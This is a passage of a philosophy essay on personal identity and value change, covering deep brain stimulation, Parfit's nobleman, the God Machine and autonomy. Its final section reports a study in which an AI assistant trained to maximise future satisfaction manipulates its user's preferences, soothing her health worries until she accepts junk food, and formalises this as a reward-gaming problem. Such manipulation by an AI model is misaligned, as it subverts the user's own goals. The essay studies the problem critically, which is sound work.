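If Clara could try the device for three months and then switch it off before deciding, she would know much more about what she was choosing. She would remember her cheerful months without music and could judge them with her old preferences restored. This answers much of Paul's worry, and it gives Clara a way to withdraw her consent. Meier and D'Sa argue that doctors should offer to check patients' treatment choices with the stimulation both on and off, and do the same for any other treatment that affects decisions and wears off quickly enough.

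Switching off the stimulation doesn't fully restore a patient's earlier state. The electrodes leave scars, and very long stimulation may cause changes that persist after it stops. Clara would keep her memories of the trial, which might affect her choice. A man who became manic under stimulation still has to repay the money he borrowed, even after he recovers. Pausing stimulation may also bring back extreme distress in patients with psychiatric disorders, or make them dangerous to themselves or others.

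A more serious difficulty is that Clara may not want to switch the device off. While it is on, she rates her life at 9 and sees little reason to go back. She also depends on her doctors to change the settings, whereas a patient on pills can stop taking them, as Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert point out. Before the trial, she could agree to pause stimulation on a fixed date and let the answer she gives then decide whether it continues. But in English law, an earlier decision can't bind a patient who is still competent, and doctors may recommend a pause but not insist on one. Clara could therefore cancel the pause while stimulated. A law that made her earlier agreement binding would prevent this, but it would also let doctors switch off a competent woman's treatment while she was asking them not to.

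## Parfit's Russian nobleman and survival through changed values

Clara could cancel her agreement to pause the stimulation because English law lets a competent person overrule her own earlier decisions. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagined a man who tries to stop his future self from overruling his decision.

A young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia expects to inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. By middle age he has lost them. He asks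 her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise.

### Who can release the wife

Normally, the person who received a promise can cancel it. If a friend promises to help you move house on Saturday and you tell her not to bother, she is free to do something else. Parfit considers a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. The husband, however, is sane and well informed, and he no longer wants to give away his land. Although the promise was about this very request, he can still cancel it, just as a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order can still call off the attack.

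Parfit concludes that if the wife accepts all this, she can consider herself still bound by her promise only if she believes that the man now asking her is, in some sense, not the man she made it to. She may feel that a later self has replaced the young socialist she married. Nobody is then left who can release her, just as nobody could release a woman who had promised a dying friend to help his children. Parfit says that the wife might sincerely believe this, not that she must.

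In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) retold the story and had the young man call his later self "corrupted", a word missing from the first version. The word invites readers to take the young man's side. Suppose instead that a young conservative fears becoming a socialist and makes his wife promise never to let him give the family's land away. His ideals are as essential to him as the nobleman's are, so his wife should be just as bound, but many readers would probably be less sure that she ought to refuse if he later changes his mind.

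Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objected that the wife's reasoning has consequences she would not accept. If the middle-aged husband is a different self, the young man signed away an inheritance that belonged to someone else. Parfit's view of selves implies that one self's promise cannot bind another, so it seems to undermine both the document and the husband's attempt to release her. About twenty years have passed, so the wife may also be a different self from the one who made the promise. She may also no longer be his wife, since marriage vows usually end when a spouse dies. If losing his ideals amounts to a death, she is a widow, and the document gives a widow no say.

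Beck also points out that the husband has changed only in part. He has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories, traits and projects, and his wife made her promise to the whole young man, not just to the socialist in him. If she is still partly bound by the promise, he still has some right to release her from it. Beck says no one can know whether the two cancel out. This seems right, and it makes the story more convincing as a portrait of divided loyalty than as a rule about who may decide what happens to the land.

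The nobleman's precaution could still help someone who fears that a superintelligence will reshape her. She could give her sister a legal veto over any change to her deepest values. The veto would work whether or not the woman who later asked for the change was a new self, but it would also give the AI a reason to start persuading the sister.

### What matters more than identity

Parfit compares people to nations. After the Norman Conquest, some of England's institutions and customs continued and others did not. Once a historian knows which ones continued, she has nothing more to learn about whether England was still the same nation. Parfit thinks that, in the same way, once we know which of the nobleman's memories, intentions and traits have lasted, we have nothing more to learn about whether the young man still exists.

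Most people find this hard to believe of themselves. They think a future person must either be them or not be them, however many links there are. In his best-known argument against treating the question of whether that person is them as the important one, Parfit uses an imaginary operation he took from the philosopher David Wiggins. Surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a different body, and both people who wake up have his memories and character.

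1. If only one half had survived the operation, the man would have survived.
2. When both halves survive, he is related to each person who wakes up just as he would have been to a single survivor.
3. He cannot be identical to both, because they are two people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other.
4. So he is identical to neither, yet his relation to each contains everything that matters in ordinary survival.
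5. What matters in survival is therefore not identity but psychological connectedness and continuity.

Of these two relations, only connectedness explains the wife's reaction. The husband is still continuous with the young man but has lost many of the direct links to him, including the one the young man cared about most.

On the biological view, which Eric Olson defends in *The Human Animal* (1997), the wife made her promise to a living human organism, and that same organism is now asking her to release him. This view avoids all of Beck's puzzles about land and marriage. It also allows the young man's fear to be rational, because people can reasonably fear things they would survive, such as dementia or disgrace. Losing his ideals would be a misfortune, but he would survive it.

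Marya Schechtman's *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) is a standard statement of the narrative view. If the husband can explain how twenty years of running an estate changed his mind about the peasants, his socialism becomes an early part of the story he tells about himself. His wife might call the change a betrayal, but her story would still be about the same man. This view has trouble with reshaping because a superintelligence could supply the story along with the new values. Schechtman requires a person's account to fit the facts reasonably well, which excludes an invented past but would less easily exclude a flattering selection of true events.

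### Many small changes

Suppose a woman keeps 95% of her values each year, and each of her original values is equally likely to be lost. After 14 years, she has about 49% of the values she started with (0.95^14 ≈ 0.49). Yet she never differed much from the woman she had been a year earlier.

The result depends on all her values being equally at risk. Suppose instead that 40% of them form a core that never changes, and that she loses one in twelve of the others each year. She again keeps 95% of her values in the first year.

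| Years | Original values left, all equally at risk | Original values left, with a fixed core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 14 | 49% | 58% |
| 45 | 10% | 41% |
| 90 | 1% | 40% |

These two women are indistinguishable in the first year, but one eventually loses nearly everything she once cared about, while the other remains recognisable for the rest of her life. Both calculations also treat a value as simply present or absent, but a woman who stops caring about cattle in particular because she has come to care about all animals has lost very little.

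If strong connectedness requires at least half of a person's values to carry over, the first woman stops being strongly connected to her original self in the fourteenth year. She remains continuous with that self throughout and is still the same organism. On the narrative view, she could probably also explain each change in turn. A rule against gradually replacing someone's values would therefore have to compare her current values with those she started with, as well as with those she held a year earlier.

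### Whether it is good to become posthuman

An ordinary life may be too short for such gradual losses to add up to much. Someone who keeps 95% of her values from each decade to the next will still have 74% of them after sixty years. After a thousand years, she would have 0.6%. Medicine that greatly extended life could therefore do slowly what the electrodes did to Clara's love of music, without anyone intending it.

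Nick Bostrom argued in *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) that such a life could be good for the person who begins it. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity, such as health, thought or emotion, far beyond what any human can now reach. He thought a person could plausibly survive the transition if it was gradual, if she freely chose each step, and if she kept her memories, many of her basic desires and her relationships. She would meet these conditions more fully in the early centuries than in the later ones. At a loss of 5% per decade, she would have few of her original desires left after a thousand years, even if she had freely chosen every step.

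In *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity* (2005), David DeGrazia separated two worries that people often express in the same words. He holds a biological view of numerical identity, so he thinks enhancement would rarely threaten a person's existence. It could change her narrative identity, her own sense of who she is, but people often change that deliberately, and the result can be authentic if the project is really theirs. This answers the fear of ceasing to exist, but not the question of whether a person has good reason to want a future in which she will care about nothing she cares about now.

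Nicholas Agar was more doubtful in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014). He argued that radical enhancement could change how people evaluate their own lives, so the contentment of people already enhanced would be poor evidence for people who were not. He compared them to the alien duplicates in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, who are quite satisfied with what they have become. A person could reasonably refuse to join the duplicates even if she knew she would be glad afterwards.

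Parfit's view leads to a position between Bostrom's and Agar's. If the woman's reason to care about her future depends on how connected she is to it, she has a strong reason to want the first hundred years and less and less reason to want the centuries after that. At every stage, she also has a strong reason to want the next few decades. So the process could be good for her when she begins it, mainly because of its early stages, and good for each of her later selves in turn.

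Suffering in advance for the sake of the last stages is harder to justify. Parfit discusses imposing a hardship on a child to give the child a greater benefit in adulthood. Most people think this can't be unfair, because the same person receives the benefit. Parfit thinks that if identity consists only of links that come in degrees, and few of them connect the child to the adult, the arrangement begins to resemble burdening one person to benefit another. A woman who endured fifty years of painful treatment to benefit someone who would share 0.6% of her values would be doing something very similar, though she would at least be imposing the burden on herself.

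### How ordinary people judge a changed person

Psychologists have asked people which changes make someone a different person. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, gave 148 Americans a story about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident. In one version he loses nothing. In the others he loses his ability to recognise objects, his memories, his desires or his moral conscience. Participants rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (complete agreement) to 7 (complete disagreement). The average rating was 2.3 when he lost nothing, 3.7 when he lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his conscience.

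In another experiment, 209 people considered pills that each removed a single trait, and rated how much the person taking the pill would change, from 0% to 100%. Moral traits averaged 61%, personality traits 52%, nonmoral desires and preferences 40%, and memories 39%. By this measure, a man who came to like Johnny Cash would seem only slightly different, while a vegetarian who stopped caring about animal suffering would seem much more altered, because she had lost a moral preference.

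The same pattern appears in families. The Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory* describes a study by Strohminger and Nichols of 248 people, mostly the spouses or partners of patients. Patients with frontotemporal dementia, which can damage moral behaviour, seemed least like the same person, followed by those with Alzheimer's disease and then those with ALS, which mainly affects movement. Changes in moral traits were strongly linked to seeing the patient as a different person, while memory loss had almost no separate effect. Relatives who saw a greater change in identity also reported a greater deterioration in their relationship with the patient.

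Kevin Tobia added the idea that the direction of a change matters. He used two versions of the story of Phineas Gage, a railway worker who survived an iron bar through his head in 1848. In one, a kind man becomes cruel, and in the other, a cruel man becomes kind. People were more likely to say that the original man no longer existed when he became cruel. However, *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral change in either direction disrupts judged identity more than memory loss does. In the experiment with the pills, removing psychopathy scored 74% and removing empathy scored 64%, so a change for the better can also seem dramatic.

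### What those judgements mean

None of this matters much to survival if "a different person" only means someone who has changed a great deal. Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, tested whether it does by repeating both stories and adding a question about how many people each story described, not counting minor characters. The table shows their results for Jim beside the original ones. Lower averages mean stronger agreement that the patient was still Jim.

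| What Jim lost | Original average | Average in the repeat | Share who counted one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 | 1.9 | 86% |
| His memories | 3.7 | 2.7 | 91% |
| His moral conscience | 4.8 | 3.2 | 93% |

People were less willing to call the patient "still Jim" after he lost his conscience, but they were no less likely to think the whole story was about one man. They also agreed overwhelmingly that the patient had been born in Chicago, where Jim grew up. The result was the same for the man who became kind or cruel. The study replicated Tobia's finding about the direction of change, but about 92% of people counted one person whichever way he changed. This figure excludes the few who counted three or more people, and excluding them did not affect the result.

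Lithuanian allows a more direct test, because it has different expressions for being the very same thing and being the same in kind. Dranseika, Nichols and Strohminger used this distinction in an experiment, according to *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika*, an announcement from INCET, a research centre in Kraków. They found that when people call a morally altered person dramatically different, they mean that his qualities have changed but he is still numerically the same person. The result is more persuasive because two of the three had published the original findings.

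Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, defended the view that people are thinking about something closer to identity than to similarity. They reasoned that if people were thinking only about similarity, they should feel the same duties to someone they love however much he has changed. In their experiment, 290 people imagined that a scientist had swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger, and that only one of the two patients could live. The share who chose to save neither patient was 7% when the operation had no psychological effect and 23% when both patients had lost their moral conscience. But in a second experiment, where 288 people were asked whom they would take home and care for, judgments of identity did not differ between losing memories, losing conscience and losing nothing.

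The drop in felt duty may also have another explanation. If a husband no longer cares about anyone, his wife may decline to rescue him because she is afraid of him, even though she has no doubt that he is her husband. Similarly, if the nobleman's wife refuses to revoke the document, she may be judging the man he has become without denying that he is the man she married.

The basic pattern seems sound. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in a public record of replication studies, lists a successful replication by Feldman and Wong in 2025. Researchers have also replicated a related finding, that people see morally good changes as closer to someone's true self than bad ones, although FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self* shows an effect about half the original size in one test. According to a summary by Peer Community in Registered Reports, both liberal and conservative participants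 in that replication also saw a change as closer to someone's true self when it agreed with the participants' own moral and political views.

A socialist would tend to see the nobleman's middle age as the loss of his true self, while a conservative might say that he had finally grown into it. If a superintelligence gave people values that their neighbours approved of, the neighbours would probably describe the change as self-discovery, so popular approval would be a poor safeguard against reshaping.

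Experiments like these can show what people mean by "the same person" and how families are likely to react to a change, but not whether anyone survived it, because most people could be mistaken about that or have no settled opinion. The reactions still matter. If a machine led a devoted father to stop caring about his children, they would probably still call him their father, but they would have lost what they valued in him.

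### People rebuilt from their writing

The nobleman keeps his body but loses his values. Some people who write for AIs hope for the reverse, that after they die a future AI will build a copy of them from their writing, with their values but not their original body. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that many different people share a writing style and a set of opinions, and that it is unclear what would make a reconstruction "really me".

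Suppose we could describe a woman completely with 1,000 yes-or-no facts, and could learn 900 of them from her writing. The other 100 can combine in about 10<sup>30</sup> ways, and each combination is a different person who could have written the same words. A superintelligence could guess better than chance because it would know what similar people are like. If it had a 90% chance of guessing each remaining fact correctly, a copy it made of her would match her on about 990 of the 1,000. The chance of a perfect match would be about 1 in 38,000.

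Some of the AI's correct guesses would not connect the copy to her. If most families in her town went to the coast each summer, the AI might give the copy a memory of going, and she might in fact have gone. But the copy would not be remembering her holiday, since it would have had the same "memory" if she had stayed at home. Parfit counts the connection between an experience and the memory of it, which is missing here. A rebuilt person may therefore resemble the original very closely while being only weakly connected to her.

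An AI that can make one copy of the dead woman can also make two. Both copies would claim to be her, but since they are two people, they cannot both be identical to her. Views of identity differ in what they imply about these cases.

| View | Ideals that fade over decades | One copy built from her writing | Two such copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The same person | Not her, since the organism is dead | Neither is her |
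| Psychological continuity, provided there is no rival | The same person | Her, if enough real links connect them | Neither is her |
| Parfit on what matters | Partly preserved | Preserved as far as the real links go | Preserved equally in both |
| Narrative | The same person, if his story makes sense | Doubtful, since the copy did not live the story it tells | Both tell her story, but they cannot both be her |

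Defenders of psychological continuity usually add the condition about rivals to avoid saying that one woman is two people. The condition has the strange consequence that the dead woman lives again if the AI makes one copy of her in Oslo, but not if it also secretly makes another in Lima, although nothing has happened to the copy in Oslo. Parfit's view avoids this because the copy in Lima does not weaken the links between the woman and the copy in Oslo.

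Parfit accepted that this is hard to feel. *Persons in Prospect* quotes his story about a man on Earth who is about to die and speaks by video to his Replica on Mars. The Replica promises to love the man's wife, look after his children and finish his book. The man finds little comfort in this, but Parfit argues that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. The Replica keeps all the man's intentions, whereas the middle-aged nobleman has abandoned the one that mattered most to him when he was young. On Parfit's view, the Replica may therefore preserve more of what matters than the nobleman does by growing older. Anyone who finds that absurd has some reason to prefer the biological view.

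### Whether the cause of a change matters

To separate the effect of a change in values from the effect of its cause, suppose there are two young socialists, Ivan and Pyotr. Ivan loses his ideals over twenty years of managing an estate and arguing with his tenants. Pyotr's uncle wants to keep the land in the family and pays for a machine that secretly alters Pyotr's mind, a little each year, until his values match Ivan's new ones. Both men keep the same proportion of their memories and other traits.

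If survival depends on psychological links, Ivan and Pyotr have survived to the same degree, because the same number of links remain. If it depends on the organism, both have survived completely. Parfit's claim about the Replica supports the same conclusion, since a machine on Mars is not how people's intentions normally last from one day to the next. The difference is that Pyotr's uncle has wronged him. That alone gives Pyotr's wife a reason to refuse to revoke the document, since revoking it would give the uncle what he paid for. She doesn't have to believe that her husband has become someone else.

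A machine that worked faster might cut far more psychological links than running an estate does. The difference in survival would then come from the number of links lost, and the machine would matter only because it cut them.

The cause of a change matters more on narrative views, because it is part of the person's story. Ivan can say which quarrels and disappointments changed his mind. Pyotr can give reasons too, but they are not why he changed. If he learned about his uncle, he would have to rewrite his account of the last twenty years. On these views, a hidden cause can damage Pyotr's identity as well as wrong him, although he need not cease to exist.

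The experiments give only indirect evidence of what ordinary people think about this. Strohminger and Nichols found that moral change mattered most whether brain damage or a pill caused it, which suggests that people attend more to what has changed than to how it changed. But neither experiment varied only the cause or compared a chosen change with a forced one.

The cause of a change in character matters more clearly to what a person deserves. Parfit imagines a ninety-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit thinks the old man may no longer deserve punishment, because so little connects him to his younger self. He adds that, on most accounts of desert, we would need to know the nature and cause of any change of character. Otherwise a thief could take a pill to remove his greed the night before his trial, then claim to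 be a later self who had stolen nothing.

The same applies to forgiveness. Suppose Pyotr discovers what his uncle did and says he is glad, because he would have hated to give the land away. If he is still the same man, he is the victim and has the standing to forgive. But his forgiveness comes from the values his uncle paid for, so it is no better evidence than Lars's contentment. If he is not the same man, his uncle did something close to killing the young socialist, and the present Pyotr has no more right to forgive that than a stranger has to release the wife from her promise.

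## The God Machine and the value of autonomy

Pyotr's uncle secretly changed a man's values to keep some land in the family. A secret change would be easier to defend if it prevented a murder. In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagined a machine that makes secret changes only to prevent wrongs as serious as murder.

Their story takes place in 2050. Engineers have built a worldwide network that can read and control individual neurons, and a computer called the God Machine uses it to monitor everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions. It can alter any of these within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. It does so only when someone intends to do something gravely wrong, such as murder or rape, and would otherwise certainly do it. The would-be murderer then "changes his mind". He feels revulsion at killing an innocent person and attributes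 it to his moral education.

The machine decides to prevent only acts that would have sent someone to prison, and the prisons close. It ignores small lies and infidelities, although people disagree about whether it should stop adultery or cheating in exams. It rarely has to intervene, because most people have also received moral enhancement, a mixture of teaching and biomedical treatment that makes them more altruistic and fair. People know that the machine exists but not how often it acts.

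### How much freedom the machine takes

Savulescu and Persson point out that the machine never alters people who don't intend grave wrongs. In the story, some people who want to be completely free take extra classes to rid themselves of evil intentions, so the machine has nothing to change. The law already forbids murder and threatens murderers with prison. The machine makes murder impossible, and preventing a murder seems better than imprisoning the murderer.

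People could also choose to be connected. Savulescu and Persson compare this to Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without following it to his death. He told his sailors to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go. They respected his autonomy by ignoring his begging, because he had given the order while clear-headed. Someone who feared his own temper could connect himself to the machine for the same reason.

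Violent criminals are unlikely to volunteer, so the machine would have to control some people against their will. Savulescu and Persson accept that this would undermine those people's autonomy, but think the welfare and rights of everyone else outweigh the loss. They quote John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use power over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that his own good is not a sufficient reason. Under this principle, their argument would not justify using a machine to make a vegetarian want steak, even if she would be happier, because she harms nobody by refusing it.

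It may be hard to confine the machine to preventing grave wrongs. In a later defence of the machine, *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) would let people commit petty theft and evade tax, although courts can send people to prison for both. They also suggest that an elected assembly could review the list of forbidden acts. But killing and torturing innocent people would stay on the list permanently, and the machine would intervene if members were about to remove them. This would protect future victims, but it would alter the intentions of people who had attacked nobody. If the permanent part of the list contained a mistake, no vote could correct it.

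### Virtue and the ability to do wrong

Savulescu and Persson devised the machine partly to answer an objection to biomedical moral enhancement from the bioethicist John Harris. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, took from this that people can't choose the good unless they can also do wrong, and that someone who has to behave well shows no virtue by doing so. He also hoped he would have the courage to choose freedom over survival.

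The reply relies on an example Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. A man called Black wants Jones to do something, and can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would make him decide in favour. Jones decides in favour for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have decided otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black, who played no part in what happened. Frankfurt concluded that people can be responsible for what they do even if they had no alternative.

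Most people under the God Machine are in Jones's position. Suppose a nurse realises that she could poison a rich patient and inherit his house, but rejects the idea because it horrifies her. The machine would have stopped her if she had decided to kill him, but it didn't have to. On Persson and Savulescu's view, she deserves as much credit as a nurse who makes the same choice in a world without the machine. People the machine does stop deserve no credit for sparing their victims.

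But nobody could tell which people the machine had stopped. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* argues that people therefore seem unable to justifiably praise themselves or others for refraining from grossly immoral acts. Suppose 1,000 people each decide to kill someone and then change their minds, and the machine causes 300 of these changes. All 1,000 remember the same experience, so each can be only 70% confident that the change was his own. In the 2016 version, the machine can also make someone forget the whole episode, so even the nurse can't be certain. This is a real drawback, although it affects what people can know about their virtue and not whether they have any.

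In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) answered that a person can lose a freedom she never uses. If officials secretly cancel her passport, she has lost something even if she never tries to travel. A seriously ill man may keep a lethal dose of painkillers in case life becomes unbearable. If the machine replaces them with sugar pills, Harris thinks it has wronged him, even if he dies without trying to take them.

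Harris is right that these people have lost something. They have lost an option, whereas Frankfurt's example concerns whether a choice is someone's own. A woman who stays at home because she loves her garden has chosen to stay, even if her passport is invalid. Harris's examples also involve options worth having, but it is hard to say what a woman loses when she can no longer torture a child. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, suggests that an Aristotelian reading of Harris's objection may help it against the God Machine argument. But he thinks defenders of the objection still have to explain why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than the good behaviour people would gain by giving it up.

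### Changing values instead of intentions

The article on objections to the machine also questions whether the idea makes sense, since intentions normally depend on beliefs and desires. Suppose Carl intends to kill his brother because he hates him and wants the family farm. If the machine removes only the intention, Carl still hates his brother and wants the farm, so he may form the same intention again five minutes later. The machine could go on removing it for years. Removing the hatred would work better, but it would also change Carl at times when he had no plan to kill anyone, and the change might last even if someone switched the machine off.

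Savulescu and Persson are less worried about changing people's dispositions than about blocking their intentions. They describe an Oxford mathematician who walks past a beggar every day and looks away. He starts taking a drug that makes him more sympathetic, feels her suffering more keenly and gives her an apple. They think he acts freely because he is responding to her need, a reason he used to ignore.

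Alfred Mele's example of Beth, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), suggests that acting for reasons may not be enough for autonomy. Ann is a philosopher who works very hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares more about other things. Their dean wants Beth to produce more, so he has psychologists find out what drives Ann. Overnight, and without Beth's knowledge, brainwashers remove the values that compete with philosophy and give her Ann's. Beth wakes up devoted to her work. On reflection, she wholeheartedly approves of her new values, and they give her good reasons for every hour she spends at her desk.

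Structural accounts of autonomy have to treat Ann and Beth alike because they consider only how a person's desires fit together now. Frankfurt accepted a similar consequence, holding that if a manipulator gives someone a new character, she is responsible for what she then does with it, since circumstances beyond our control form all of us. Historical accounts can distinguish the two women because they also consider how a person acquired her desires. Mele denies that Beth holds her new values autonomously, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to assess and revise her values and left her practically unable to give up the new ones. He makes an exception for changes that people arrange for themselves, so Beth's consent beforehand could affect her autonomy on his account, while on a structural account only her approval after waking counts.

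The historical account better explains why Beth seems to have lost something, but its implications for her later life are less clear. Suppose over the next twenty years she writes books, trains students and turns down a well-paid job because she would rather do philosophy. If she has reconsidered her values many times, it seems harsh to say that none of them is hers. Yet she has always reconsidered them by standards that the dean paid to have instilled in her. Her later reflection makes the values more her own only if it could have led her to give them up, and a skilled manipulator could make sure it never would.

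### Plum and the neuroscientists

Derk Pereboom, a philosopher who denies that people deserve blame in a deterministic world, devised four cases that make it harder to rely on a person's history. This version is from his *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* (2014). In every case, Professor Plum kills Ms White for personal gain. He thinks it over beforehand, can respond to reasons, and wants to act on the desire that moves him. The cases differ only in what causes his selfish reasoning.

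| Cause | How it works |
|---|---|
| A button | Neuroscientists alter Plum's brain by remote control just before he starts thinking about whether to kill her |
| Early programming | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time |
| Strict training | His family and community trained him to be selfish before he was old enough to resist |
| Ordinary causes | He had a normal upbringing, in a world where past events and the laws of nature determine everything |

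Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not to blame when the neuroscientists press the button. He then argues that each case in the table is too similar to the next for blame to begin at any point, so Plum is not to blame even when his selfishness has ordinary causes. According to Pereboom, Plum is excused in every case because causes beyond his control determined his decision.

The philosopher Michael McKenna distinguished two kinds of reply. A soft-line reply looks for a morally important difference between the cases. For example, the button and Beth's brainwashers interfere with an adult's reasoning, whereas an ordinary upbringing helps create the ability to reason. But this does not separate ordinary causes from early programming, because the newborn Plum did not yet have an ability to reason that the programming could bypass. Someone who gives a soft-line reply must find another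 difference there, which Pereboom can then remove by rewriting the case.

McKenna himself gives a hard-line reply that challenges the argument's starting point. Unless we already accept Pereboom's conclusion, it is an open question whether the Plum with an ordinary upbringing is to blame. If no important difference separates the cases, it is also an open question whether Plum is to blame when the neuroscientists press the button. This is consistent, but hard to believe about a man whose brain was under remote control moments earlier. It is easier to accept if the neuroscientists are also to blame and have wronged Plum as well as Ms White.

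The four cases are about blame, so they don't settle what autonomy is worth. A woman who thinks nobody deserves blame may still have good reason to want to choose her own career. But the cases do show that we can't object to reshaping a person's preferences merely because the new ones have an outside cause, since her old ones did too.

### Whether an agent with aims differs from physics

The online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly compares living under a superintelligence to living under the laws of physics, which people obey in every detail without being coerced. It suggests that weaker minds could likewise still make their own decisions in a world that a superintelligence had optimised.

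The comparison leaves out a distinction that William James made in 1890. Iron filings drawn towards a magnet will press against a card that blocks their way, but if someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, Romeo climbs it or finds a way round. Romeo changes his path to reach a fixed goal, whereas the filings follow a fixed path that may not reach the magnet.

Suppose Ruth is choosing between an Italian class and a choir. If physics determines her choice, it does so partly through her reasons. Had she cared more about singing, she would have joined the choir, and nothing in physics would have steered her back to Italian. A machine that aimed to get her into the Italian class would detect that she was wavering and try another way to influence her. The outcome would then depend less on what she cared about, which is a good reason to call the machine's influence control.

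The essay anticipates part of this by saying that a superintelligence could aim, among other things, not to coerce people. If it wanted Ruth's choice to depend on Ruth, it would have no reason to correct her. An agent's aims therefore threaten her autonomy only if the agent wants a particular answer from her, as the God Machine does about murder but not about Italian.

Another difference is that physics can't adopt new aims. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave is unfree even if his kind master never interferes, because the master could interfere at any time. By that standard, even the nurse is unfree. Harris also compared the God Machine to slavery, and Persson and Savulescu replied that it resembles the laws of a decent state, which restrict people only a little. That fairly describes what the machine forbids, but a machine that can alter any intention could forbid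 far more if its rules changed, and nobody would notice.

### If the machine always chose better

Autonomy can be valuable as a means to welfare, because people usually know what suits them and care more than anyone else about how their own lives go. It may also be valuable in itself. If so, a life that a person directs is better in one respect than an equally happy life that someone else directs for them.

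A machine that always chose better than she did would remove most of the first kind of value. But it could advise her instead of overruling her. Suppose she would get 30 of 100 important decisions wrong on her own. If she took the machine's advice in 27 of those cases, she would make only three mistakes. Giving the machine the final say would prevent those three, but she would lose the final say over all 100. Even someone who placed only modest value on autonomy for its own sake could prefer the advice, unless one of the three mistakes was likely to be disastrous.

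Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is often cited to support the idea that more than welfare matters, at least if welfare means pleasant experience. Nozick imagined an experience machine that could make someone feel she was writing a great novel or making a friend while she floated in a tank. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do things as well as feel that we are doing them. He then added a transformation machine, which could turn its user into any sort of person she wished to be while she remained herself. It could make her brave rather than just make her feel brave. Nozick thought becoming brave and then plugging into the experience machine would still not satisfy her. He was most disturbed that such machines would live our lives for us.

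People may be reluctant to plug into Nozick's experience machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine. When he told them only that their real life was quite different, roughly half wanted to stay. People's reluctance to plug in is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how much they value reality.

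The transformation machine is closer to reshaping. In effect, the dean put Beth through one. If it matters whether Beth or the dean decided to use it, then something matters besides the character she ended up with. Nozick noted that some people would consider it cheating to use the machine even on themselves. He replied that someone who used it once would still face new challenges, and that her new abilities would be no less earned than those she owed to her genes and early childhood. But he wondered whether she would have anything left to do if she could use it as often as she liked.

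Even if autonomy is valuable in itself, other things can outweigh it. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes David DeGrazia's warning against exaggerating the value of freedom, since moral behaviour is also extremely important, however free it is. This is persuasive about murder, which harms someone else, but less so about a woman's choice of career, because a bad choice would mostly harm her. She might reasonably let a machine make some of her decisions, as people already let accountants handle their taxes, provided that it could not change her values and that she could take the decisions back.

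## An assistant that can change what its user wants

An AI assistant could change its user's values even if nobody meant it to. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman called Alice who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health would satisfy her more than encouraging good habits. It soothes her, and she ends up eating fast food without guilt, truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

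Whether the assistant has served Alice depends on whether we judge by what she wanted before it changed her preferences or by what she wanted afterward. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of such cases and used it to compare eight accounts of what an assistant should aim for.

### The model in words and symbols

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. The AI acts in a series of steps, each action can change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores each step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too, and let the AI's actions change it. Their model, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has five parts:

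- *S*, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, each written *θ*. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how she judges outcomes, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A*, the actions available to the AI.
- *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that the world moves to *s*′ and the person to *θ*′ if the AI takes action *a* when they are in *s* and *θ*.
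- *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′), the score that a person in cognitive state *θ* gives to a step in which action *a* takes the world from *s* to *s*′.

The AI can influence the person because the person's next cognitive state, *θ*′, may depend on the AI's action, *a*. Two cognitive states can score the same step differently, so nobody can add up a total without first choosing which state's scores to use.

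The model covers changes in belief as well as preference, because the cognitive state *θ* includes both. A shopper's *θ* changes whether she comes to believe that fluoride does nothing or stops caring about her teeth.

### Two evenings

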